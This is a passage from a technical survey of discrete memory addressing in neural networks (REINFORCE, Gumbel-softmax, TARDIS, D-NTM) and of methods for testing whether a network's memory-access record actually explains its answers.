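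With an LSTM controller, the tree network learned to reverse, search, merge, sort and add, and at most 0.12% of its output sequences contained an error. An LSTM with ordinary dense attention got 16% of the merging sequences and 25% of the sorting sequences wrong. Andrychowicz and Kurach then tested the tree network with a memory four times larger and inputs two to four times longer than any in training. It still made no errors on reversing, and its error rates were 1.68% on searching and 2.48% on merging. Addition was the only task on which it didn't generalize to longer inputs.

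These networks began with the whole input loaded into the leaves, one item per slot, so they didn't have to learn where to store it. But Andrychowicz and Kurach also tested the tree with an initially empty memory and no LSTM, so everything it remembered had to be in the tree. It had to imitate a stack, a queue and a priority queue. It made no errors on the stack and the queue, even with four times the memory, and failed on 0.2% of the longer priority-queue sequences.

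This shows that REINFORCE can train hard addressing without a recurrent controller, so the D-NTM's failure has some other cause as well. Two differences seem important. The summaries in the tree help with each turn, and the network gets feedback on every item it retrieves, whereas the D-NTM gets only one reward, at the end of a story.

Andrychowicz and Kurach also built a dense version, which weights each leaf by the probability of reaching it. It was slightly easier to train but generalised less well to larger memories. They report no figures for this comparison.

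In use, the tree network always takes the more probable branch, so its accesses are repeatable. But a complete record must include the summaries as well as the leaf. In a tree with 32 slots, each write changes one leaf and the five branching points above it, which can redirect later accesses. Slots that the network did not visit can therefore influence which slot it reads next, even though their contents are not part of what it reads.

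The record can still reveal the procedure. A small network that sorted eight items visited them in sorted order. Andrychowicz and Kurach worked out that one of the six numbers at each branching point indicated which side held the smallest unvisited item, but they did not decipher the other five.

### Training on the right slot where labels exist

If the designer knows which slot the network should access, training can directly raise the probability of that labelled slot, without a reward. When slot 2 is correct, the gradient of $\log p(2)$ with respect to its score is 1 − 0.340 = 0.660, with no sampling noise. The REINFORCE mean was 0.224 because, on average, REINFORCE multiplies the supervised gradient by the probability of drawing the correct slot. Labels therefore help most when the correct slot is improbable. If slot 4 is correct, the supervised gradient is 0.924, about 13 times the REINFORCE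 mean for that slot.

The labels in bAbI identify statements, not slots. If the network chooses where to write, the correct slot to read depends on where it put the statement. A designer can either fix the location, for example by writing the fifth statement to slot 5, or use a journal of writes to look up which slot holds the statement when the question is asked.

Training a controller on the correct head movements does not guarantee that it will work on longer inputs. When Zaremba and colleagues supplied these movements, a feedforward controller learned to copy and reverse sequences perfectly in tests of up to 20,000 steps, but recurrent controllers often also learned the length of the training sequences. After one was trained to reverse sequences of at most 10 symbols, its choice of action became uncertain when a sequence continued past that length. Reward-trained controllers failed in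 much the same way, so the problem was the controller's own memory, not how it learned the movements. These experiments had no external memory to write to, and the feedforward controller could not do addition because it had nowhere to store the carry.

A task can also have more than one correct procedure. Networks trained by reward on addition found three different paths over the digits, all of them correct. Labels would have limited them to one, and an auditor who checked the record against a single expected path would have wrongly rejected the other two.

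A small number of labelled examples may be enough to get training by reward started. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language*, Dietz and Klakow (2021) used REINFORCE to train a network to supply the missing closing brackets in nested sequences, with an external memory where it could store symbols and retrieve them from either end. Networks with random starting weights got stuck in poor strategies. Dietz and Klakow then trained the network on the steps of a correct solution, stopped early, added noise, and continued with REINFORCE. This network learned sequences of 10 symbols, mastered sequences of 100 after some initial mistakes, and was still improving at 1,000 when the time limit ran out.

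Dietz and Klakow published no accuracy figures, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They judged the networks by reading their action traces, because they found that scores often did not show whether a network had learned the real procedure. For instance, very short sequences can be solved without the stored order of the brackets, and starting with them taught the network a strategy that failed later. They also avoided an LSTM controller, because it can learn to rely on its own state and underuse the external memory.

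Full supervision can achieve more when the designer knows the algorithm. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) restricted a network to a finite set of predefined states and trained it on the correct transitions between them. The network got perfect test scores, and they could prove that the learned algorithms were correct for any input. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) applies a similar idea to sorting. A network trained on 16 items executed every step correctly on 64 and 128, but it needed carefully chosen supervision and a design with much of the algorithm built in. The standard network in the same study often produced the sorted list before the reference algorithm would have finished, so its correct answers came from some other procedure.

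### Reward-trained writing in language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have also used rewards to train language models to manage a store of text notes. The model decides whether to add, update or delete a note, or do nothing. *Memory Type Varies* (2026) describes a line of work in which the reward depends on the accuracy of later answers. Both the operations and the notes are easy to read, unlike the vectors in a D-NTM.

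*Memory-R1* (2025) reports the best results of its time on LoCoMo, a test with questions about long conversations, after training on only 152 examples. So few were presumably enough because a pretrained language model makes many sensible choices from the start, and so earns rewards far more often than a network that begins by drawing slots at random.

It is still hard to tell which memory operations contributed to a reward. A note may matter only much later, and most notes never bear on a question, as *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) points out. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Hindsight Memory-PRM* that when one final score depends on $K$ independent operations, the signal-to-noise ratio for each operation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Their agent made about 37 decisions per training episode, so the ratio for each would be about a sixth of what it would be for a single decision.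 Their training method also compares several attempts at the same episode by subtracting the group's average score from each attempt's score. This leaves zero when every attempt gets the same score, which happened in nearly half of the groups.

Their remedy uses the access record, and it works only because that record is exact. A fixed program retrieves the notes, and the system logs which ones the program fetches and which ones the answer cites. A note that was never fetched can't have affected the result, and 74.6% of the notes on LoCoMo were never fetched. For certain test questions, the system also deletes the cited note, asks again, and gives the note more credit if the answer changes from right to wrong. With these deletion tests, accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 70.2% to 77.5%.

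*Learning What to Remember* (Tang, Liu and Sarabi, 2026) improves the baseline instead. Its model rewrites a short text memory after each passage of a document, and the baseline is the score that the previous version of the memory would have earned on the remaining passages. That version is fixed before the model writes the new one, so subtracting its score leaves the mean gradient unchanged, just as subtracting the baseline of 0.34 did. After training, the average memory on scientific papers shrank from 202 tokens (words or parts of words) to 43, and the score for extracting relations between the papers' methods, tasks and results rose from 15.5 to 26.5 out of 100.

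## Choosing one slot with Gumbel-softmax

REINFORCE gradients are noisy because they use only the slot drawn and the reward that followed. Gumbel-softmax also draws a slot at random, but it separates the randomness from the slot scores so that backpropagation can estimate how changing any slot's score would have altered the read. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) and *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) introduced the method independently.

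### Drawing a slot by adding noise

For each slot, the program draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and converts it into Gumbel noise. It adds the noise to the slot's score and picks the slot with the highest total:

$$g_i = -\log(-\log u_i), \qquad i^{*} = \arg\max_i\,\bigl[s(i)+g_i\bigr]$$

The scores in the four-slot example are 1.2, 1.0, 0.3 and −0.5. Suppose the noise is −0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are then 1.0, 1.9, 0.4 and 0.0, so the network picks slot 2, although slot 1 has the highest score.

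This procedure picks each slot with exactly its softmax probability. We can see why by treating the draw as a race. $-\log u_i$ behaves like a random waiting time with an average of 1. Dividing it by $e^{s(i)}$ gives slots with higher scores shorter times on average, and the slot with the highest total has the shortest time. In the example the times are 0.37, 0.15, 0.67 and 1.00, so slot 2 wins. With waiting times of this kind, each slot's chance of winning is its rate, $e^{s(i)}$, divided by the sum of all the rates. For slot 1 this is 3.320/7.995, or 0.415, as in the softmax formula.

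All the randomness now comes from the noise, which doesn't depend on the network's parameters. Once the noise is fixed, the choice is a deterministic function of the scores. But it is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

### Smoothing the choice

Gumbel-softmax replaces the step with a softmax of the noisy scores, divided by a temperature $\tau$:

$$w(i) = \frac{\exp\bigl((s(i)+g_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl((s(j)+g_j)/\tau\bigr)}$$

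The table applies this to the example, with slots that hold 10, 0, 0 and 4.

| Temperature | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Value read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 2.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Discrete choice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

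The temperature changes how much weight the winner gets, but not which slot wins. Training can now use the derivative of the read with respect to each score, which is $w(j)\,(M(j)-r)/\tau$. At temperature 1, these derivatives are 1.69, −1.47, −0.33 and 0.12. A single draw therefore gives a training signal to all four slots, including the three that lost.

### Setting the temperature

Lowering the temperature makes the gradients noisier but brings the function they are computed for closer to a hard read. This trade-off is easy to calculate for a memory with two equally scored slots that hold 10 and 0. A hard read returns 5 on average, and the true derivative of that average with respect to the first slot's score is 2.5.

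At temperature 1, the Gumbel-softmax gradient estimate averages 1.67, a third too low, with a standard deviation of 0.75. At temperature 0.1, the average is 2.48, but the standard deviation rises to 5.9. Most draws at the lower temperature have a clear winner and a gradient near zero, while the occasional near-tie gives a gradient of up to 25. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean takes about 20 draws at temperature 1 and about 575 at temperature 0.1.

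Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training, but stop well above zero. In one experiment the minimum was 0.5, at which the winning slot in the four-slot example still gets only 81% of the weight. They found that various schedules worked, and Maddison and colleagues got good results with fixed temperatures. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), however, favors Gumbel-softmax for its stability in training only if the temperature is carefully scheduled.

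If the temperature is too high, the network can also learn to depend on blends. A choice among four slots can carry at most two bits of information, whereas four adjustable weights can carry much more. If later layers learn to use the extra information, switching to hard choices destroys it. Maddison and colleagues prove that a temperature of at most $1/(n-1)$, for $n$ options, stops the weights from settling on a precise blend. This limit is about 0.33 for four slots and 0.001 for 1,000. They call this guideline conservative, and their own best temperatures were 1 for four options and 2/3 for eight. Neither of the 2016 papers measured accuracy on a choice among more than ten options, so an engineer with a large memory has to find a workable temperature by experiment.

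### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator uses the discrete choice in the forward pass and the gradient of the smooth weights in the backward pass. In the four-slot example, the network reads slot 2 and gets exactly 0. The backward pass then uses the derivatives 1.69, −1.47, −0.33 and 0.12, which are computed from a smooth read that would have returned 2.62.

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the idea in a 2012 lecture for units that output 0 or 1. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) named it and called it "clearly a biased estimator". According to the paper, the estimate has the right sign for a single layer of units, but this is not guaranteed through several layers.

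Even with a single choice, the sign can be wrong. Suppose the two slots again hold 10 and 0, and the right answer is 4. Reading the 10 gives a squared error of 36 and reading the 0 gives 16, so the network should always read the 0. But after it reads the 0, a slightly higher value would reduce the error, so the backward pass raises the score of the slot that holds the 10. After it reads the 10, the backward pass lowers that score. At temperature 1, training settles where the two effects balance, with the network reading the 10 about 37% of the time and an average squared error of about 23 instead of 16. REINFORCE doesn't have this bias and, given enough draws, would learn to read the 0.

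The backward pass also needs the contents of every slot, because each slot's derivative depends on what it holds. Training therefore takes more compute as the memory grows, even though the forward pass reads only one slot.

Jang and colleagues compared these estimators on images of handwritten digits. In one task the network saw the top half of a digit and predicted the bottom half, using two layers of 20 ten-way choices. In the other it learned to generate digits from 20 ten-way choices. They evaluated every network with discrete choices, including those trained with smooth ones. The scores are losses, so lower is better.

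| Training method | Completing digits | Generating digits |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 73.1 | 110.6 |
| MuProp | 63.0 | 107.0 |
| Straight-through without Gumbel noise | 61.8 | 110.9 |
| Gumbel-softmax, smooth in training | 59.0 | 101.5 |
| Gumbel-softmax, straight-through | 59.7 | 107.8 |

*MuProp* (2015) introduced an unbiased estimator that uses derivative information to reduce the noise of REINFORCE. It slightly beat straight-through Gumbel-softmax at generating digits. The smooth version of Gumbel-softmax did best on both tasks, so smooth training followed by hard use doesn't always fail.

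Maddison and colleagues got closer results when they compared their smooth method with reward-based methods. On digit completion with two layers of binary choices and one draw per example, the smooth method had a loss of 58.5, compared with 61.4 for a REINFORCE variant that used learned baselines. With 50 draws per example, a different REINFORCE variant had the lower loss, 51.8 compared with 53.4. This may be because averaging over more draws reduces noise but not bias.

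### What the auditor can record

The smooth version is a form of dense addressing, so a list of winning slots is incomplete in the same way as any trimmed record. At a temperature of 0.1, the three losing slots in the example together receive only about 0.0001 of the weight, but small unlisted writes can still add up over a long run.

The record is exact only if the forward pass uses the discrete choice for both reads and writes. The straight-through estimator does this during training as well as in use. A network trained with smooth weights does so only after the engineer switches it to discrete choices, and the engineer must then measure its accuracy again. The D-NTM shows how much accuracy can drop after such a switch.

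Research on logic-gate networks, in which each unit learns which logical operation to apply, has examined this switch more closely. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) defines the discretization gap as the change in a trained network's expected loss when each unit switches to its most probable option. The gap can be positive or negative, and even when it is zero, a different set of discrete choices might do better. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses the straight-through version so that training more closely matches how the network is used. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) similarly warns that parameters fitted to smooth trajectories may behave incorrectly in an exact simulation that counts individual molecules.

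*GeoMotionGPT* (2026) describes a network that turns human movement into a sequence of discrete codes, chosen from a set of 512. Removing the straight-through step, with the rest of the training unchanged, raised its validation loss from 0.36 to 0.99 and left 323 codes unused. Jang and colleagues found the opposite on digits, so neither keeping nor removing the step is a safe default.

Like the D-NTM, a model trained with the straight-through method still works differently in training and in use, because designers usually drop the noise after training and take the highest score, as GeoMotionGPT does. A designer who keeps the noise should log it or its seed so that an auditor can reproduce the run.

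### TARDIS

*Memory Augmented Neural Networks with Wormhole Connections* (Gulcehre, Chandar and Bengio, 2017) applied straight-through Gumbel-softmax to a writable memory. Its network, TARDIS, has an LSTM controller and reads exactly one slot per step. The main difference from the D-NTM is that TARDIS doesn't have to learn where to write.

With $k$ slots, TARDIS fills slots 1 to $k$ in order during the first $k$ steps. After that, each step overwrites the slot it has just read. An auditor who has the list of reads can therefore work out which slot each write changed. Each write replaces the contents of slot $i$ with a compressed copy of the controller's state $h_t$, given by $M_t(i) = W_m h_t$, where $W_m$ is a learned matrix.

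Each slot holds the result of a single write, but reading a slot destroys its contents. If two later questions depend on the same fact, the controller must copy that fact into its new state the first time it reads the slot. The copy may be imperfect, and the auditor has to trace it back to the original through a chain of states. Gulcehre and colleagues calculate that, with random reads, the average chain in a memory of 50 slots has three links after 200 steps.

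These chains also help with training, because the error signal can travel back through a few links instead of every step. Gulcehre and colleagues prove that the signal need not fade over long gaps if the network reads the right slot. They give this as a reason the hard D-NTM learned some tasks faster than the dense one.

To choose a slot to read, TARDIS scores each one with a small network. The network uses the controller's state, the current input, the slot's contents and fixed address, and a count of how often TARDIS has read the slot. TARDIS subtracts 100 from the score of the slot it read last, which effectively prevents it from reading the same slot twice in a row. The controller sets the temperature, so nobody has to tune it by hand, and the value always stays below 1.

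As described, the TARDIS forward pass samples a slot from the noisy weights, whereas the standard method takes the slot with the largest noisy weight. With the example weights at temperature 1, slot 2 would be chosen only 56% of the time, even though its noisy weight is the largest. The extra random draw changes the probability of choosing each slot, so anyone who reimplements TARDIS should decide which version to use.

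Two further gates control how much of the read and of the previous state enters the controller's new cell contents. They use Gumbel-sigmoid, the two-option version of Gumbel-softmax, at a fixed temperature of 0.3. Gulcehre and colleagues chose it because its values stay close to 0 or 1, and they found it easier to train than an ordinary sigmoid. But at this temperature, a gate with even odds of opening still takes a value between 0.05 and 0.95 about 41% of the time. An access record for TARDIS should include the read gate's value, because a slot can appear in the record even when the gate is almost closed. Even a closed gate doesn't block the read completely, since the read also feeds the LSTM's other gates and the output layer.

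### How TARDIS performed

Gulcehre and colleagues trained TARDIS with both REINFORCE and straight-through Gumbel-softmax, and compared it with an LSTM without external memory. In the pen-stroke task, the network receives the strokes of several handwritten digits and must then list the digits in order. With 15 digits, the input averages 599 steps.

| Task and measure | LSTM | TARDIS, REINFORCE | TARDIS, Gumbel-softmax |
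|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next character, bits per character | 1.28 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| Pen strokes, 5 digits, error | 3.00% | 2.09% | 1.89% |
| Pen strokes, 10 digits, error | 3.54% | 2.56% | 2.23% |
| Pen strokes, 15 digits, error | 8.81% | 3.67% | 3.09% |
| Sentence pairs, accuracy | 81.7% | 82.4% | 84.3% |

Gumbel-softmax did better than REINFORCE in every row and learned the pen-stroke task faster. Some of the differences are small, and the tables don't show how much results varied between training runs. The advantage over the LSTM on 15 digits is much larger, which suggests that the memory helps most when the input is long.

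Gulcehre and colleagues did not train a dense TARDIS, so their experiments don't show how much hard addressing hurts performance. On sentence pairs, the nearest comparison is with an earlier network that used dense attention and scored 83.5%, but its design differs in other ways. TARDIS succeeded at copying and associative recall whether it was trained with Gumbel-softmax or REINFORCE. The dense NTM and dense D-NTM also succeeded at both tasks, but the hard D-NTM had failed at recall. Gumbel-softmax can't be the reason TARDIS succeeded at recall, since the REINFORCE version did too. The simpler write rule is a more likely explanation. Success meant a low loss at the longest training length, so the copying and recall results don't measure performance on longer sequences.

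The REINFORCE version of TARDIS also tended to bypass its memory. Early in training, the controller could lower the loss with its own state, so REINFORCE rewarded random reads. To correct this, Gulcehre and colleagues added a second output layer that predicts the answer from the read and the current input, without the controller's state, and rewarded each read according to that prediction. After training, this layer scored 1.28 bits per character, close to the full network's 1.26. The reads therefore contained nearly all the information needed for the predictions. This doesn't establish that the full network used them, because its controller may have held the same information.

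### Choosing an operation instead of a slot

Gumbel-softmax can also make a network's operations auditable. In *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution*, Silva (2026) trained a network to run short programs on a set of registers, which are numbered stores like memory slots. At each step the network picks one of eight named operations, such as ADD or SHIFT LEFT. Training uses Gumbel-softmax with a temperature that falls from 2.0 to 0.5, and during evaluation the network runs the highest-scoring operation.

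Silva tested the record by comparing the chosen operations and every intermediate register value with those of a reference machine. In the main benchmark, the network reproduced the reference execution exactly. The operations needed a separate check because AND and MULTIPLY perform the same calculation in this system, so a network could log the wrong one and still produce the right numbers.

However, this is weak evidence for learned memory addressing. Each register access is discrete, but the instruction supplies the register numbers, so the network doesn't have to find the right one. The instruction also names the operation, and during training every step is labeled with the correct choice. The network also has a separate neural memory, which it reads and writes with dense, NTM-style weights. A log of its register accesses would omit anything that passed through that memory.

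## Testing whether the access record explains the answer

Silva could check each logged operation against a reference machine that ran the same program. A network that learns its own way of using memory has no such reference. An auditor therefore has to change something inside the network and see whether the answer changes in the way the record would lead one to expect. There is no settled way to do this. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a survey that now covers papers up to 2025, consider the methods for evaluating explanations still immature. The procedure below is a proposal, although researchers have carried out parts of it:

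1. Replay the record and check that it reproduces the memory.
2. Erase or swap the contents of a listed slot and measure the change in the output.
3. Alter the unlisted slots while holding the recorded addresses fixed, then let the network choose its addresses again.
4. Reset the controller's state between storing and answering.
5. Try to decode what the slots hold.

### Two invented networks with the same record

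An invented example shows why one test is not enough. Networks A and B are both given the facts that John is in the garden and Mary is in the kitchen, and must then output where John is. Each memory slot holds a name and a place, with the garden stored as 1 and the kitchen as −1. Both networks put John's entry in slot 1 and Mary's in slot 2, and leave slots 3 and 4 blank. For the question about John, both networks give the four slots scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0 and 0. Sparsemax turns these into weights of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, so the read returns 0.8 for the place.

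The output score is $y = h + 0.5\,r$, where $r$ is the read and $h$ is what the controller's own state contributes. A positive score means "garden". The value of $h$ is 0.6 in network A, whose controller has also kept John's location in its state, and 0.1 in network B.

| Change | Read | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0, garden | 0.5, garden |
| Erase the place in slot 1 | −0.1 | 0.55, garden | 0.05, garden |
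| Swap the place in slot 1 to the kitchen | −1.0 | 0.1, garden | −0.4, kitchen |
| Add a false entry in slot 3, recorded weights held | 0.8 | 1.0, garden | 0.5, garden |
| Add a false entry in slot 3, weights chosen again | −0.4 | 0.4, garden | −0.1, kitchen |
| Reset the controller | 0.8 | 0.4, garden | 0.4, garden |
| Blank the whole memory | 0 | 0.6, garden | 0.1, garden |

### Replaying the record

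The auditor starts from the memory's initial contents, applies the recorded writes one by one, and compares the result with copies of the memory saved during the run. The auditor also recalculates each read from the listed slots and their weights. A difference larger than rounding error means the record is incomplete. In the SAM example, the network cleared slot 4, which held the value 4, and then added 0.6. A log of only write weights and vectors would miss the clearing and rebuild the slot as 4.6 instead of 0.6.

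This test comes first because the record determines what to change in the other tests. Both invented networks pass it, which means their records account for everything in the memory, but a record that passes may still have little to do with the answer.

### Changing a listed slot

The auditor pauses the run just before the network answers, changes one listed slot, holds the weights fixed and lets the run continue. Erasing is the simplest change, but the result can be hard to interpret. In the example, erasing John's place leaves only a trace of Mary's place in the read, and the controller's contribution outweighs it, so both networks still answer "garden". In a real network, a blank slot may also produce an input that the later layers never received in training, so the answer might change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because a fact is missing.

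A swap tests a more specific prediction. The auditor runs a second story that differs only in putting John in the kitchen, and copies slot 1 from that run into the original run. If the answer depends on slot 1, it should change to "kitchen". Network B's answer changes this way. Network A's score falls from 1.0 to 0.1, but its answer stays the same, so the memory affects the output without determining it. As a control, swapping Mary's place changes either network's score by only 0.1, compared with 0.9 for John's.

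If the answer doesn't change, the network may be bypassing its memory, or it may have the same fact in another slot. It may also have read the slot at an earlier step and carried the fact forward. The auditor can use the journal of writes to find every slot that received the fact and change them all from the moment the fact was written.

La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2021) give an example of this kind of redundancy in *A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*, though they edited the input and not the slots. Their simplified DNC reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. In one story, a woman meets a boy through a video game, they talk every day and fall in love, and then they meet in person. The network gave 89% to the ending in which they become a loving couple. This fell to 61% when the researchers changed the last sentence to say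 that the two never met, and to 78% when they instead changed the third sentence to say that the two never talked again. The choice reversed only when both sentences were changed, which left the loving couple at 37%. An auditor who had tested one sentence at a time would have concluded that neither decided the answer.

### Changing the unlisted slots

If the recorded addresses are held fixed, changing the contents of the unlisted slots should not change the output at all. Larger changes make the test more sensitive. If a trimmed dense record omits 1,000 slots with weights of 0.0005 each, adding 1 to each of those slots raises the read by 0.5. Any change in the output means either that unlisted slots have some weight or that their contents reach the answer by another route. Both invented networks pass, as should any network with exact zeros in its final weights.

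The auditor then makes the same change but lets the network choose its addresses again. In the example, the auditor fills slot 3 with a false entry that puts John in the kitchen. This entry matches the key slightly better than the original, with a score of 1.6. Sparsemax now gives slot 3 a weight of 0.7 and slot 1 a weight of 0.3. The read becomes −0.4, and network B answers "kitchen".

A changed answer here means that the contents of slot 3 could have altered the choice of slot. The record is still accurate for the original run. If the answer stays the same, either the choice was robust to that particular change or the network wasn't relying on its reads, as in network A. When the network draws its slots at random, the auditor has to reuse the original random numbers, because a new draw could change the slot by itself.

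### Separating the controller from the memory

To test for a bypass, the auditor runs the story as usual, then resets the controller's state to its starting value before asking the question. In an LSTM, this includes the hidden state and the cell state. Many designs also feed the last read back into the controller, so the auditor should clear that too. The auditor leaves the memory unchanged, along with any record of slot usage or writing order.

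If accuracy over many stories stays high after a reset, the memory contains enough to answer the questions, but the intact network may not rely on it. Both invented networks still answer "garden" after a reset. Their scores are more informative than their answers, because network A's score falls by 0.6 and network B's by only 0.1.

If accuracy falls, the controller was carrying something that the answer needs. This could be the fact itself, which would be a bypass, or only the fact's location in memory. Blanking the memory while keeping the controller's state helps to distinguish these cases, since the location is useless without the contents. Network A would still answer correctly about John in most stories. Network B gives the right answer this time, but if its 0.1 is a fixed bias towards "garden", it would be wrong whenever John was in the kitchen. Tests that use questions with two possible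 answers therefore need many stories, with each answer correct in half of them. The RL-NTM and the recurrent D-NTM would be good candidates for these tests because both showed signs of bypassing their memories.

In *Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*, La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2020) ran a milder version of this test on their simplified DNC. They set the LSTM's output to the final layer to zero, so the reads were that layer's only direct input. Accuracy at choosing story endings fell from 72.1% to 68.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The reads therefore contain most of what the task requires. But the LSTM still kept its state from the story while it read the endings, and it chose what to read from memory. Network A would also pass this test, although its controller can answer without the memory.

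A designer can also remove the direct path from the input to the classifier. La Rosa tested a version of Memory Wrap in which the classifier receives only the read, so the input can affect the answer only through the choice of slots. When trained on small sets of images, this version outperformed the same image networks without a memory.

### Decoding what the slots hold

*Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms* is one of the few attempts to check what learned memory contents mean. In it, an NTM and a network with a stack memory, both with LSTM controllers, learned to reverse sequences of random 9-bit vectors. The training sequences had at most five vectors, but both networks could also reverse longer ones.

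To find out how, the researchers averaged each network's behaviour over 500 sequences of equal length. For the NTM, they calculated the mean address at each step, $\sum_i w_t(i)\,i$, in a memory with slots numbered 0 to 19. In the plots, the NTM appeared to write to consecutive slots from slot 17 onwards, wrap round after slot 19, and then read the same slots in reverse. A sequence of five vectors would fill slots 17, 18, 19, 0 and 1.

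They then checked this hypothesis against the memory contents. They collected the vector stored in one slot at one time step from every run, and labelled each vector with the input that should be there if the hypothesis were correct. In a t-SNE plot, which places similar vectors close together, vectors with the same label formed compact clusters. When they deliberately used a wrong hypothesis, the labels were mixed together.

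The second task was to evaluate expressions such as 8 + 6 × 3 / 2 − 4, where "/" means remainder and every intermediate result is reduced to its last digit. Only the stack network could evaluate expressions with more additions and subtractions than it was trained on. It emptied its stack at each plus or minus sign and pushed a new entry at each multiplication or remainder sign. The hypothesis that best fitted its behaviour also required the controller to hold five values, including the running total and the pending operators. A log of the stack alone would therefore omit much of the calculation, even if every entry were readable.

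Mean addresses can mislead an auditor. If a head puts half its weight on slot 0 and half on slot 19, the mean address is 9.5, even though the head didn't access slot 9 or slot 10. The researchers also judged the clusters by eye, and they didn't change the memory contents to test whether the output would change too. An auditor can get a numerical result by training a small classifier to predict the stored fact from a slot's contents and measuring its accuracy on new runs.

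High accuracy means the slot contains the fact in a form the classifier can find. Low accuracy may mean the fact isn't there, or that the network encodes it in a way this classifier can't learn. Neither result shows whether the network uses the fact. In the invented example, John's place is equally easy to decode in both networks, so the auditor still needs the swap.

### Ranking parts of the input by their reads

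People who want an explanation usually want to know which words or events led to the answer, not only which slots. La Rosa and colleagues built their simplified DNC to provide this information. A tracking program records which input the network was processing when it wrote to each slot. It also lists the most heavily weighted slots at each step while the network produces its answer. It then ranks parts of the input by how often their linked slots appear in those lists.

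La Rosa and colleagues first tried this on an agent that walks down a corridor of 25 steps and must then turn north or south. It sees a symbol at every step, but only one gives the right direction, and a number at the start indicates which. They checked whether the step with that symbol was in one of the two most-read memory slots when the agent reached the junction. They allowed two because the agent may also need the number from the start. Over ten training runs, the two slots included the right step most of the time, and in at least 60% of cases even in the worst runs. If each step had its own slot, two slots chosen at random would include the right one only 8% of the time. The match rate rose during training along with the agent's reward, as one would expect if the agent was learning to use that slot.

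On the story task, the researchers tracked the ten most-read slots at each step of the chosen ending and used them to rank the story's four sentences. They then gave the network a single sentence and measured how often it chose the same ending as it had with the full story. They repeated the test on an untrained network and one trained with shuffled labels, because a ranking that reflects what a network has learned should change when the training changes.

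| Sentence given alone | Normal training | No training | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 63.8% | 56.0% | 51.8% |
| Random | 55.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Lowest-ranked | 53.6% | 55.4% | 62.8% |

The ranking does contain information, since the top sentence beats a random one by 8.2 points and the gap between top and bottom almost disappears in the untrained network. But La Rosa and colleagues overstate this result by calling the top sentences "prime implicants", a term from logic for a minimal set of facts that guarantees a conclusion. The network matched its earlier choice only 63.8% of the time, and guessing between the two endings would match it about half the time.

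The ranking also depends on how many slots the program tracks. On the development set, the top sentence reproduced the network's choice 75.6% of the time when the program tracked one slot per head and step, and 71.1% with 25 slots. When it tracked every slot above the median weight, the rate fell to 40.0%, below the 48.9% for the bottom sentence. An auditor has to choose a cut-off because the read weights are dense. Sparse or hard addressing would remove that choice for a single read, but the auditor would still have to decide how to combine reads from several heads and steps.

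Counting reads is also a poor measure of influence. In the love story, the second sentence received 21% of the relevance score, but rewriting it did not change the network's confidence.

Tracking takes a few seconds per story. LIME, a general method that removes words at random and fits a simple model to the results, took about 15 minutes and gave most of its weight to words in the endings and little to the story. When the classifier ignores the memory, La Rosa suggests using gradients to measure how much each read contributed to the answer.

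### From internal vectors back to words

Tracking worked less well for single words than for whole sentences. La Rosa and colleagues reduced, but could not eliminate, the mixing of words in the LSTM's state by not feeding earlier reads back into the controller. Meister and colleagues studied the same difficulty in text classifiers, where attention weights correspond to read weights and the encoder's internal vectors to slots.

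The experiments used three datasets with two classes each. The classifiers labelled IMDb and SST texts as positive or negative, and 20News texts by topic. The training sets ranged from 1,426 texts for 20News to 25,000 for IMDb. One classifier used a bidirectional LSTM, and the other used a small two-layer transformer. Their accuracy ranged from 79% to 91%.

Meister and colleagues measured importance in two ways. The gradient measure is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's vector, as a share of the total for all words. The leave-one-out measure is how much the output changes when they remove the word. They also applied both measures to the internal vectors, and compared the resulting rankings with the attention weights. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. Each cell gives the results for IMDb, 20News and SST in that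 order.

| Classifier and measure | Compared with | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient | Internal vectors | 0.77, 0.78, 0.80 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 |
| LSTM, gradient | Words | 0.36, 0.24, 0.25 | 0.31, 0.25, 0.45 |
| LSTM, leave-one-out | Internal vectors | 0.79, 0.70, 0.49 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.98 |
| LSTM, leave-one-out | Words | 0.31, 0.17, 0.35 | 0.25, 0.23, 0.34 |
| Transformer, gradient | Internal vectors | 0.76, 0.62, 0.89 | 0.92, 0.76, 0.88 |
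| Transformer, gradient | Words | 0.67, 0.54, 0.72 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.67 |
| Transformer, leave-one-out | Internal vectors | 0.10, 0.05, 0.16 | 0.19, 0.15, 0.25 |
| Transformer, leave-one-out | Words | 0.20, 0.05, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.14, 0.30 |

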